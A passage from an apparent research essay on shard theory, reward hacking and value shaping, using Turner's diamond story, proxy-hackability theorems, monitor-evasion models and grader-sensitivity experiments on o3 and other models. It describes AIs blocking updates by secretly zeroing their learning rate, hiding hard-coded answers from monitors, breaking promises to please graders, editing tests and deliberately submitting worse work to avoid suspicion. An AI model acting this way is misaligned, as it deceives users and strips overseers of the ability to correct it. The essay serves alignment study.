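The tasks then become more varied, from simple walks to mazes and simulated chess games, and each ends near a diamond. The diamond shard grows the most because it contributes to every success, while skill at mazes helps only in mazes. As the AI learns to predict the results of its actions, this shard begins to influence its plans, and the AI can pursue diamonds in ways that no one has rewarded. The AI also acquires a drive for power, which is useful for many tasks, and weaker interests in games, human approval and reward.

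Eventually the AI understands its own training well enough to predict how further updates would change it. It tries to prevent updates that would make it care less about diamonds, because it would then make fewer of them. Turner imagines it trying out updates on copies of itself and restoring an earlier version if its values start to drift. It could also cancel an update by secretly setting its learning rate to zero. In the end its conflicting shards combine into one stable set of goals, in which diamonds dominate.

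Turner presents this as a template with open questions. One is that an AI that thinks of itself as a robot standing near a diamond may later discover that it is software running on many servers, and it isn't clear what "near" would then mean to it. Nate Soares criticized the story in *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, and Turner replied that one of the main ways he expects the story to fail is that the diamond shard doesn't form properly. John Wentworth argued that errors in the trainers' labels would teach the AI the wrong concept.

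### Where salience enters

Salience could affect how soon a hack takes over. In the formula for shards, *c*<sub>i</sub>(*x*) is zero when the context doesn't activate a shard, so the shard has no effect on the choice. Suppose the coding agent's log-odds of hard-coding on hard tasks are −9.2 when the idea of copying test answers is inactive, and that the idea adds 4.6 when fully active. The probability of hard-coding is then 0.01% in the first case and 1% in the second. With the plain policy gradient, the hack would take over after about 12,500 units of training in the first case and 135 in the second.

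Salience also determines what the agent learns. The slope of the logit with respect to *b*<sub>i</sub>(*a*) is *c*<sub>i</sub>(*x*), so an update leaves the strength of an inactive shard unchanged. An agent that never considers the hack gets no reinforcement for it. But penalties can't weaken an inactive shard either, so an inclination to copy answers could survive training unchanged and take effect the first time a task activates it. The same limit applies to honesty, since training that never makes the agent think about the user can't directly strengthen its concern for the user.

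An agent can notice a hack and still not use it. The probability of hard-coding is the chance that the agent thinks of it multiplied by the chance that it then goes ahead. If the agent thinks of hard-coding in half of its attempts and goes ahead 2% of those times, it hard-codes in 1% of attempts. Lowering either figure a hundredfold reduces this to 0.01%. For a capable agent, lowering the second is more useful, because a good programmer almost always notices what a set of tests doesn't check.

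Training can strengthen or weaken an agent's reasoning against cheating, depending on the reward. On an easy task, an agent might consider hard-coding, decide it would cheat the user, and write an honest program that earns the full 1.0. The update can then strengthen the reasoning along with the program. On a hard task, suppose one hard-coded program scores 1.0 and the honest ones in its group score 0.6 each. GRPO then makes the honest outputs less likely, including any reasoning in them about why cheating would be wrong.

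The idea that conduct depends on what a person notices is much older than machine learning. Iris Murdoch, in *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970), describes a woman who thinks her daughter-in-law is common and noisy but always treats her well. Through patient, fair attention, she comes to see the younger woman as spontaneous and refreshingly simple. Murdoch thought most moral work happens in this kind of attention, before any moment of choice. Jay Garfield, in *Buddhist Ethics* (2021), similarly reads the Buddhist tradition as training people to perceive the world less selfishly, so that they respond to it with more care. The comparison with gradient training fails because Murdoch's character corrects herself by looking again at a real person and succeeds if she sees that person justly, whereas a policy gradient only raises the score of a model's outputs. Under such training, the mother-in-law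 would have received the same reward before and after her change of heart, because she behaved equally well throughout.

### Which steps support the practical claim?

Much of the argument supports only the descriptive claim that reward changes a model without becoming its goal. The examples of the pizza, the reward button and the soldier on the grenade, along with the comparison with evolution, suggest that an agent can learn to care about something other than its reward, but not that it will care about what its developers intended.

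The case against robust grading gives the practical claim only limited support, because it concerns agents that are trying to get high evaluations. It gives a good reason not to build such agents, but an agent can learn to game its score without having the score as its goal, as the boat did. As *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* points out, if some harmful action would earn a very high reward, developers still need a reason to think that the agent won't discover it during training.

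The practical claim depends mainly on steps from the diamond story. Developers have to reinforce the intended concept instead of a similar one, before the agent can game its training. The resulting value then has to be active in situations where gaming is possible. If the reward is underspecified, these steps might be enough, because an early lead for honesty can last.

If the reward is misspecified, the value must also survive updates that favour gaming, and the shard-theory case depends on the agent to protect that value. An ordinary model in training can't set its own learning rate. It can decline to game the reward, but it has to do so almost every time over a very large number of attempts. An agent with more control over its training could protect its values more reliably, including any mistaken ones, which its developers would then find much harder to correct.

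## The reply that every shaping signal is itself a proxy

Critics of value shaping can accept that a model that cared about its users would have no reason to cheat them, and still ask how developers would produce one. Developers have to choose which thoughts, documents or patterns of internal activity to encourage, and they have to base that choice on something they can measure. That measurement is itself a proxy for the value they want, and training favours whatever scores well on it.

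Suppose the coding agent's developers also use a judging model that reads the agent's reasoning and adds 0.5 to the reward when the reasoning shows concern for the user. An honest attempt with such reasoning now earns 1.1 on average, more than the 1.0 for hard-coding without it. But a hard-coded program that comes with a paragraph about the user's needs earns 1.5, because the bonus the developers meant for concern goes to any reasoning that expresses it.

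### How good does a proxy have to be?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), worked out what a completely safe proxy would require. They call a proxy unhackable if raising the average proxy reward can never lower the average true reward. It is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

*J*<sub>proxy</sub>(π) < *J*<sub>proxy</sub>(π′) and *J*<sub>true</sub>(π) > *J*<sub>true</sub>(π′),

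where *J* is the average total reward that a policy earns.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to its owner. If the robot earns a point for the attic and nothing for the other rooms, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning both of the others. If it earns a point each for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable even though it omits the kitchen, because no set of rooms scores higher than a set the owner values more.

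This robot has only eight policies, since it either cleans each room or doesn't. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. A language model has far more freedom, because it can give each output any probability. They prove that over the set of all such policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. This remains true when considering only policies that already score well, or only those that are nearly deterministic.

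The coding agent example shows why the condition is so strict. Suppose the agent has a third option, admitting that it can't do the task, which is worth 0.1 because it saves the user some time. A careful developer builds a grader that ranks the three actions correctly.

| Action | Worth to the user | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Admitting failure | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Hard-coding | 0 | 0 |

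An agent that always admits failure gets a reward of 0.5 and is worth 0.1. An agent that works honestly a third of the time and hard-codes the rest gets a reward of only 0.33 but is worth 0.2. The less useful agent gets the higher reward, even though the grader ranks every single action correctly. This happens because admitting failure is halfway between hard-coding and honest work in reward, but only a sixth of the way in worth. The grader therefore misranks it against any mix of the two in which the agent works honestly between a sixth and half of the time. To prevent this, the developer would have to set the reward for admitting failure at exactly one sixth, and be just as exact about every other possible output.

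No grader of reasoning or character will meet that standard, but failing it may do no harm. In the table, honest work has both the highest reward and the highest worth, so training for long enough still leads to it. Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking." Their definition also counts disagreements that no one needs to worry about. A reward for washing dishes is hackable if some policy would solve climate change and leave the plates dirty, but an agent is very unlikely to come across that policy while learning to wash dishes.

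The definition is also too lenient in one respect. On easy tasks, honest and hard-coded programs both earn 1.0. Because the reward is constant across those two actions, it counts as unhackable, even though it doesn't favour the honest program and so doesn't protect the user. If programs can also fail and earn nothing, the same reward becomes hackable, because an agent that always hard-codes earns more than one that writes a good program half the time and a broken one the other half.

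Skalse and colleagues suggest treating learned rewards as aids to learning a policy rather than as specifications to optimize, and say developers should check the policy before using it. This is close to Turner's view of the loss as a chisel. They also suggest limiting which policies the model can reach or how hard training optimizes, and a supporter of value shaping could reasonably describe it as a way to do this.

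### Changing the path or changing the goal

An older theorem concerns bonuses paid along the way. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, considered an agent that moves through a series of states and earns reward as it goes. They give each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and add the following bonus whenever the agent moves from *s* to *s*′:

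*F* = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

Here γ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. Adding up the discounted bonuses over a whole task cancels the intermediate potentials, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the final state has a potential of zero, the total is −Φ(*s*₀), where *s*₀ is the starting state. The agent can't change its starting state, so the bonus doesn't change which policies are best.

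Ng and colleagues also prove that any added reward that is not potential-based may change which policies are best, unless the developer knows more about the environment. They trace several well-known failures to such rewards. In one, an agent learned to ride a bicycle in circles to collect a shaping reward (Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, lecture slides). With γ = 1, a potential-based bonus removes the incentive to circle, because the agent gains no net bonus by returning to where it started.

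This creates a dilemma for anyone who shapes values with rewards. Suppose the coding agent's bonus for concern is potential-based, so that the agent gains 0.5 when it writes about the user and loses 0.5 when it finishes. Honest work then earns 0.6 again and hard-coding earns 1.0, so hard-coding is still the best policy. If the developers let the agent keep the bonus, they have changed the objective, and the best policy is now to hard-code while writing about the user. They could instead deduct 0.5 from every hard-coded program, which would make honest work the best policy. But they would need a reliable way to recognize hard-coding, and that would give them a better grader.

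A shard theorist can answer that value shaping is supposed to change only the path. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003), Wiewiora studied agents that store an estimate of each action's future reward. He showed that an agent that receives potential-based bonuses makes the same updates throughout learning as one that receives no bonuses but starts with different estimates, so the bonus works like an initial inclination.

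That can be enough on easy tasks. On hard tasks, as the earlier calculation showed, it only delays hard-coding, though the delay may outlast the training run.

The theorem covers only added rewards. Developers can also change the documents a model learns from or the instructions it reads during training, and neither change adds a term to the reward. These methods therefore escape the formal version of the dilemma, but developers still need some way to tell which documents or instructions worked.

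### Penalties and imperfect monitors

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, starts from an incident in which an AI model carried out an unauthorized cyberattack, although it seemed to understand the safety instructions against it. Baum analyses an agent that earns reward for accomplishing a mission and loses some when an imperfect monitor detects that it has broken a safety rule. Breaking the rule pays better on average if

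*R*<sub>break</sub> − *qF* > *R*<sub>obey</sub>,

where *q* is the chance that the monitor detects the violation and *F* is the size of the penalty.

On hard tasks, the coding agent gets a reward of 1.0 for hard-coding answers and 0.6 for honest work. With a penalty of 1, the monitor has to catch more than 40% of hard-coded programs for honest work to get the higher average reward. Suppose it catches 60% of ordinary hard-coded programs but only 10% of those that disguise the copied answers. Ordinary hard-coding then gets 0.4 on average and disguised hard-coding 0.9, so training will favour the disguise once the agent has tried it. Baum argues that more training can make a model less safe in this way. A better monitor raises the share caught, *q*, only until the agent finds violations that the monitor misses.

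In *Fixed or just hidden?*, Hochberg (2026) distinguishes penalizing cheating from no longer rewarding it. Suppose a successful cheat earns reward *v*, cheating reduces the net reward by *k*, and hiding the cheating reduces it by a further *c*. Open cheating is detected with probability *d*<sub>0</sub> and concealed cheating with probability *d*<sub>K</sub>. If detected cheats always forfeit their reward, the expected net reward is *v*(1 − *d*<sub>0</sub>) − *k* for open cheating and *v*(1 − *d*<sub>K</sub>) − *c* − *k* for concealed cheating.

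Suppose the model can't do a task honestly, with *v* = 1, *k* = 0.05, *c* = 0.1, and detection rates of 80% for open cheating and 20% for concealed cheating. Open cheating earns 0.15, concealed cheating earns 0.65, and giving up earns nothing, so the penalty selects for concealment. If the developers also reward the model for reporting that it failed, they have to offer at least 0.65 for reporting to earn as much as concealed cheating, and close to the full task reward if concealment is easy and usually works. If they instead repair the task so that cheating earns no reward, open cheating nets −0.05 and concealed cheating −0.15, so giving up is better than both. This is an argument for improving the proxy wherever possible.

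Baum also concludes that when breaking the rules increases reward, reward optimization can favour treating them as obstacles to get round, instead of as evidence of what the developers intended. It can also favour motivated reasoning, which works backwards from a convenient conclusion, even if no one grades the reasoning. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) provides some evidence of this. A language model read other models' reasoning alongside the written principles they were supposed to follow, and rated it from 1 for genuine to 5 for fully motivated. On every task, the reasoning became more motivated as reinforcement learning continued, and the models used it to justify breaking their principles. According to the paper, motivated reasoning can also fool language models used as monitors, so the true increase could be larger than the ratings suggest.

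Shard theorists can fairly object that the inequality shows only which behaviour earns more reward. An agent could acquire a habit of disguised hard-coding without ever thinking of the rule as an obstacle, and it would earn the same reward. This objection supports the descriptive claim that reward need not become the agent's goal, but the user gets a worthless program in either case.

Baum argues that alignment training may not solve the problem either, because an agent that can distinguish it from task training can learn to follow the rules only during alignment training. Experiments with opposing RL, discussed later, test how well an agent keeps the values it was taught when tasks reward violating them.

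### Mistakes in the labels

The best-developed informal version of the reply is in the comments on *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), the essay that tells Turner's diamond story. John Wentworth wrote that the story's main fatal flaw is its assumption of perfect labels, meaning that the trainers never reward the AI for approaching the wrong object. If the trainers make mistakes, an AI that responds to whatever they reward will earn more reward than one that responds to diamonds, and training will strengthen the wrong response.

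Quintin Pope replied that learners rarely work out what generates their rewards. People know about their own reward circuitry only because neuroscientists discovered it. Neural networks tend to memorize a few exceptions to a simple rule before they learn a more complicated rule that explains the exceptions.

Wentworth partly accepted this but thought simple patterns in the mistakes would be enough. In an early experiment with human feedback, a robot that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to hold its gripper where it looked to the raters as if it were grasping, which didn't require a theory of the raters.

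Pope then suggested that the AI would acquire a shard for diamonds, another for things that trainers mistake for diamonds, and many other variants. The disagreement was ultimately about how fast one variant outgrows another. Suppose the trainers reward 1,000 approaches, 990 to diamonds and 10 to convincing glass imitations. Wentworth expects a shard's weight to grow exponentially with the number of cases it gets right. If each case doubled the weight, the ten extra cases would give the second shard 1,024 times the weight of the diamond shard. Turner expects a smooth relationship, in which occasional mistakes only slightly weaken the intended value.

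The simple formula for shards supports Turner on this point. Since an update strengthens only active shards, the two shards' strengths would be in a ratio of about 1,000 to 990 after equal updates. But when the AI encounters a glass imitation, the diamond shard is inactive, so the other shard can determine the action almost alone. This matters for proxy gaming because a shard that formed where the grader was wrong becomes active when the grader is wrong again, though it may not matter to someone who just wants a lot of diamonds.

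Turner also asked for an example of an exploiting shard that the AI could learn early, before it understood its trainers. He thinks many imperfect shards make an agent's values more robust, since losing or distorting one leaves the others. Wentworth expects the shards' errors to be correlated, so a situation that causes an error in one will often cause errors in the rest.

Wentworth also objected that the story rewards being near diamonds but never rewards making them, so the AI might come to dislike diamonds that are far away. He would instead reward the AI for the total amount of diamond in existence. He thinks such problems are easy to spot if one assumes that the AI will pursue whatever produced its reward. Even if Turner is right that this assumption is often false, it is still useful for checking a training plan for mistakes.

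Nate Soares argues in *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* that an AI that only ever learns about diamonds won't learn to think. To make it more intelligent, the trainers have to set it tasks that require thought, and the rewards for those tasks will also promote other goals, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. The AI may also come to value glitter, stylized cuts or closeness to diamonds. When it later reflects on its conflicting drives, no one can be sure which will survive. Similarly, someone who enjoys mocking a rival group but feels slightly uneasy about it may, after reflection, keep either the enjoyment or the unease.

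Turner asked why the AI would not acquire the diamond value as well as these other values. If the diamond shard is strong when the AI resolves conflicts among its values, it will weigh against any resolution that produces no diamonds. Another commenter doubted that the outcome depends on strength, and expected the drives most closely tied to planning and reflection to prevail. For example, a person may have a strong urge to eat ice cream whenever it is in front of them and still not count eating it among their important values. Safety training might produce similar inclinations, which the AI learns to work around.

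Another suggestion in the same discussion was to reward the AI whenever its reflection ends in wanting more diamonds. But the trainers could reward only the conclusion they observed, and an AI with other aims could state the same conclusion. The critics' point applies to this new signal because it is easier to satisfy than the value it stands for.

### What selection favours

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), the AI safety researchers Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris put reward-seeking and shard-like motives in one framework. In their model, a pattern of thought gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it produces causes training to strengthen it. They call patterns that do this well "fit". For a coding agent that earns reward from its tests and from a reward model, wanting to pass correct tests is not the fittest motive, because the agent could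 earn more by also passing incorrect tests and pleasing the reward model. A flawed reward therefore puts the motives the developers intended at a disadvantage.

Three kinds of motive can be maximally fit in the basic model. An AI might pursue reward, or something close to it such as its own influence after training. It might have a long-term goal and earn reward to survive training and pursue that goal later. Or it might have a patchwork of narrow motives that together earn the most reward, which is closest to shard theory. Varied training favors a general motive such as seeking reward over the patchwork, because a general motive also works on unfamiliar tasks.

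In this model, whether a motive emerges from training depends on its prior as well as its fitness. Mallen and Shlegeris compare selection to evidence that updates this prior, which is whatever made the motive likely before selection began. Many current models probably finish training without learning some hacks that would have earned reward, because they never tried them. Intended motives might also start with an advantage if developers make them very salient to the model, which value shaping tries to do.

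Under the earlier formula for training with a penalty on departures from the starting model, with a penalty weight of 0.1 and an extra reward of 0.4 for hard-coding, the odds of hard-coding grow about 55-fold. The agent must therefore start out hard-coding less than 0.02% of the time to stay below 1% at the end. If the developers improve the grader until the extra reward is 0.2, the odds grow only about sevenfold, and a starting rate of 0.14% is low enough. A better reward makes value shaping easier, so the two approaches are less opposed than the debate suggests.

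Selection also continues after each training run. Developers keep the models and methods that do well on their tests and drop the others, so they select for high scores even if no model pursues reward. One commenter on Soares's objections proposed using this selection deliberately by training a million AIs with slightly different rewards, studying which came closest to valuing diamonds, and using the findings to repeat the process. The commenter recognized that the AIs that seemed to improve might only have become better at lying.

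Developers' tests can help if they measure something that training doesn't reward. For example, developers can offer an AI a high reward for doing something harmful. An AI that only wants reward will accept, and the developers will see that it needs to change. An AI that wants to keep its influence will refuse in order to avoid detection. Such a test therefore removes one bad motive and may favour another that is harder to find.

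The follow-up essay *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* defends the model as a good guide in the short to medium term, but concedes that it leaves out how reflection and deliberation change an AI's motives. This omission matters here because Turner expects reflection to protect a value once the AI is capable enough, while Soares expects reflection to destroy it.

### How hard training searches

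Every choice of what to encourage relies on a proxy, but some proxies are put under much more optimization pressure than others. Suppose developers write 20 sets of documents about honesty, train a model on each, and keep the one with the lowest measured rate of cheating. If the sets are equally good, the optimizer's curse described earlier will make the winner look better than it is by about 1.9 standard deviations on average, compared with 4.9 for the best of a million outputs. Reinforcement learning also builds on each error it finds, while developers choose among the documents only once. Using the judge's score as a reward therefore puts much more pressure on the judge than using it for an occasional check.

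*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares training the weights, selecting among outputs and rewriting the prompt as ways of exploiting a proxy. Proxy gaming can therefore occur without reinforcement learning. In one production system, a revised prompt raised the share of explanations that a judging model approved from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects. A developer who searches for the prompt or document that makes a model sound most honest could similarly improve how it sounds without making it more honest.

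Wahi also explains why an inaccurate proxy may be harmless. If a grader gives every output the same undeserved bonus, its scores are all wrong but it still ranks the outputs correctly, so optimizing it does no damage. A method that can change the model a lot may move it in directions where the grader is accurate, while a small change can be enough to bring out a nearby exploit. Wahi therefore distinguishes the policies a method could produce from those a particular search will find. The theorem on hackable rewards concerns only whether bad policies exist.

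It is harder to settle whether an early value lasts long enough to matter. One commenter on the diamond story argued that larger networks might depend less on the order of training, because each update changes them less and they may keep many competing explanations instead of building on the first that works. The commenter also said it seemed too good to be true that the quirks of gradient descent should be exactly the tool that alignment needs. Turner replied, as in his earlier essay, that training reinforces only what the agent tries. That is true, but the agent may still try the exploit.

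Training for too long and stopping too soon carry different risks, both named in the title of Steven Byrnes's essay *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025). Long training on a flawed reward gives the model more chances to learn the flaws. Stopping early leaves it with whatever values the first stages strengthened, which may be a liking for glitter instead of diamonds. If the rewards are only underspecified, developers can keep training without pushing the model towards gaming, and they can add examples that separate the intended value from similar ones. If gaming earns more reward than the intended behaviour, further training gives gaming more time to replace that behaviour.

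In the discussion of his story, Turner accepted that the rewards have to be reasonably good in the situations the AI actually encounters. He rejects the demand for a grader that is right about every plan an AI could imagine. This reduces what developers have to get right, and it may be enough for a robot walking up to a few hundred objects. But a language model can produce millions of outputs for the same grader, some after reading the grader's error messages, so the situations it encounters can include many of the grader's mistakes.

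## Do trained models come to pursue reward?

When language models began hard-coding test answers in large numbers, people asked Turner whether this refuted his 2022 essay. After reassessing the essay, he thinks it doesn't, because the models were gaming proxies, whereas the essay was about systems that pursue reward itself. He admits that he had drafted a post conceding that some of his predictions had failed before he remembered this distinction.

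### What Turner still predicts

Turner identifies three claims in the essay: that reward is not by definition what a trained system optimizes, that reward functions don't represent goals in realistic settings, and that systems trained by reinforcement learning won't primarily optimize the reward signal. He stands by all three, but only the third, a prediction about trained systems, can be tested by experiment.

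He has dropped one argument for that prediction. In 2022 he argued that reward could become a system's main goal only if the system was already thinking about reward early in training, while its values were forming. Otherwise it would acquire other values first, as children come to care about their friends long before they learn about the brain's reward system. But a language model's pretraining text describes reward functions and AIs that exploit them, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start.

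Turner gives two other reasons why he now thinks reward optimization is more likely than he used to. First, models may have learned from their training data that clever AIs always pursue reward, and may act that way once they see themselves as clever AIs. Second, it now seems easy to deliberately make a language model prioritize reward, perhaps just by telling it to.

He still predicts that it won't happen spontaneously. He would count himself wrong if someone published a credible result in which a model:

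- chooses more reward without completing the task over completing the task without the extra reward, more than 70% of the time across varied tasks;
- does so after standard reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximize reward or training on examples of it;
- tries to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by tampering with the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

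The requirement to influence the signal is strict. A coding agent could care only about its score, work out what its grader likes, and supply it every time without ever tampering with the scoring system. Turner's prediction could be correct even if such agents were common.

As evidence on tampering, Turner cites a 2024 Anthropic experiment on how specification gaming might develop into something worse. In a controlled setting, the researchers tried to lead a Claude model gradually towards modifying its own reward function. By Turner's count, it did so in 8 of 33,000 trials, or about 0.024%. This is evidence against the old assumption that any system trained on reward will take control of the reward if it can, but it is weak evidence about the models of 2026. A low rate can also grow if training rewards the behaviour. In the running example, a hack that started at 0.024% of attempts and earned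 0.4 more reward than honest work would reach half of all attempts after about 5,200 units of training under the plain policy gradient.

Turner also concedes that when he wrote the reassessment, no one had a reliable way to test why an AI took a particular action. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and some of it mentions reward. But a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating how AIs talk in its training data. Or it may be pursuing reward, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites a finding by Thaman that 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale, often one that presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. A model that thinks its solution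 is legitimate may not be pursuing reward.

### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

In 2026, Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, developed a test that doesn't depend on what a model writes about its motives.

Training can't easily distinguish a model that serves its users from one that serves its grader. On easy tasks, the coding agent earns full reward with either motive, and on hard tasks it earns more by serving its grader, so no mixture of these tasks gives more reward for serving users. Even with a perfect grader, the two motives would only earn equal reward, assuming the agent that serves the grader understands it correctly.

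The researchers therefore change what a model believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly. They fine-tune the model (train it further) on thousands of invented memos, news articles and papers written as if the belief were true. They don't use the simpler method of stating the belief in a prompt because many of the beliefs are implausible, and a capable model might take the statement for a test and do whatever it thought the testers wanted.

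Changing one belief at a time did not reveal whom a model was trying to please. A model that adopts a coding style after learning that graders like it might be trying to please the graders, or it might have inferred that users like the style too. In preliminary trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned of a fictional EU law that required a particular style. It reasoned that the leadership must endorse the law, and complied.

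In the final method, called contrastive synthetic document fine-tuning, each copy of the model learns two conflicting preferences. One copy learns that the grader prefers a feature *f* and that users prefer the alternative, while a second copy learns the reverse. If *R*<sub>1</sub> is how often the first copy's output has the feature and *R*<sub>2</sub> how often the second's does, the measure is

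Δ = logit(*R*<sub>1</sub>) − logit(*R*<sub>2</sub>),

where logit(*R*) is the log-odds of *R*. Suppose the feature is a list comprehension, a compact way to build a list in Python, and the alternative is an ordinary loop. If the first copy writes comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, then Δ is about 2.2 and the model leans towards the grader. A model that favours users gets a negative Δ, and one that ignores both gets zero. The documents describe only what graders and others prefer, never how AI models respond, so the copies have no behaviour to imitate.

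Højmark and colleagues first tried this method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with publicly available weights. They had trained one version to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards pleasing the grader. The researchers attribute this to its training, since the original model already leaned that way and this version had learned its role least well.

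### What changed as o3 trained

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. The researchers fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three choices of coding style, two directions of belief, and six pairings of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law (the control). They then measured the copies' style on 14 coding evaluations.

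On average across these evaluations, late checkpoints favoured the grader more than early ones did in every pairing that included it. Pairings without the grader changed comparatively little, so the models had not simply become more willing to obey whomever the documents described. The increase was clear on short Python tasks, but the evidence was mixed on more realistic programming exercises and on coding tasks with a moral dilemma.

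Coding style is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing the job. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks no matter what while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the same thing with those two preferences swapped.

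| Checkpoint | Broke promise: grader rewards completion | Broke promise: grader rewards honesty | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The odds of a broken promise were about twice as high under one belief as under the other for the early checkpoint, and about 68 times as high for the late checkpoint. A task that gave the model an incentive to falsify regulatory reports produced a similar pattern.

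The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time before reading any of the documents, so that figure doesn't show that they made an honest model dishonest. Its behaviour changed greatly when it learned that the grader rewards honesty. It then kept its promise, even though the documents described a leadership that wanted the task done. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much discussion of honesty made honesty more salient, whatever the grader was said to reward, which is a small point in favour of value shaping.

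In one transcript, which the researchers picked as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalls that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasons that the grader runs unit tests, which will fail if it keeps its word, and concludes that it should make the promise and break it, giving the expected grade more weight than honesty.

### Training that pays for hacking

Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, supplied versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 that it had trained by reinforcement learning on coding tasks with exploitable tests. Both models had learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems.

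Højmark and colleagues compared each trained model with its original on short Python tasks. For the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average shift towards the grader's preference across all three rivals rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The training documents were about OpenAI's graders and leadership, which may be less relevant to a model from another company. Redwood's researchers had also independently formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b had internalized the training more.

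A habit of editing test files would not lead a model to switch from loops to comprehensions, and the documents never mentioned the exploits. At least in gpt-oss-120b, rewarding one kind of hack seems to have taught the model a more general motive of satisfying its grader. This counts against the hope that a misspecified reward will only strengthen a narrow shard for a particular trick. The unintended motive can be broad enough to affect behavior on tasks that have no loophole.

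In research Anthropic published in August 2026, models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). But misbehaviour can spread this way without reward-seeking, since a model might go from cheating to lying without considering its grader.

Reward-seeking would also make value shaping harder. If developers grade a model on how well it lives up to a written account of its values, a reward-seeking model may learn what earns a high grade without otherwise changing. Højmark and colleagues expect this to become more common. They cite earlier work, by several of the same researchers, in which training against scheming generalized significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

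### How close this comes to Turner's criteria

The o3 checkpoints come closest to meeting the requirement that training be standard. No one told the models to maximize reward or showed them how, and their sensitivity to the grader grew during a production run. But this was one run of one model family, and it left out the safety training that developers normally add before release. The researchers don't know how much of the tendency such training would remove.

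Turner's 70% threshold applies when a model must choose between reward and the task, which these experiments did not require. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time, but doing so both earned reward and completed the task. In the style experiments, either style would complete the task. One transcript comes closer to what Turner asked for: a user requests an odd number, but information attached to the request shows that the grader rewards even ones. The late checkpoint openly disregards the user and satisfies the grader. The researchers chose this example by hand as well. Across their tests designed to elicit reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42% of transcripts, well below 70%.

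Broken promises and coding styles also don't interfere with the reward signal. Some o3 checkpoints searched for the grading script and read it, in up to a third of samples on some tests, but reading a grader doesn't change the scores it gives. A case from Anthropic's system card (a published safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview comes closer to interference. The model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This looks like an attempt to deceive whoever assigns the score, but a single episode can't show a reliable preference.

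Turner's prediction therefore holds for now, but his essay is less reassuring than it seemed. As far as these experiments can show, reward is not the main goal of any model tested. But it does influence some models' choices, and in late o3 it outweighed a promise and the stated wishes of the company's leadership. Shard theory can accommodate this as a reward shard alongside others, and Turner expected capable agents to have a secondary motive of this kind. Anyone who hopes to shape a model's values has to account for that motive, even if it never becomes dominant.

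The implanted beliefs are another reason for caution, because fine-tuning produces a new model and the conclusions are meant to apply to the original. The fine-tuned copies could usually recall the documents when asked directly, but often failed to use them in complicated tasks. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found a related weakness. The researchers trained a model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good values, then rewarded it for hacking 103 coding problems whose tests were deliberately wrong. The hacking still led to wider misalignment.

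Weak belief in the documents is a bigger problem for null results than for positive ones. A model that shows no lean towards its grader may not care about the grader, or it may not have absorbed the documents. The late o3 checkpoint changed its behaviour dramatically, so it evidently had absorbed them. Højmark and colleagues also considered whether later checkpoints might absorb documents better or reason for longer, and found that neither explained the trend.

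Evidence from inside models doesn't depend on implanted beliefs. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represents more and less hackable tasks differently, and that this distinction grew during training. When the researchers suppressed the model's representation of its grader, its behaviour shifted and it earned less reward. That shouldn't have happened if the model never used its beliefs about grading.

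### Why less cheating doesn't reveal the motive

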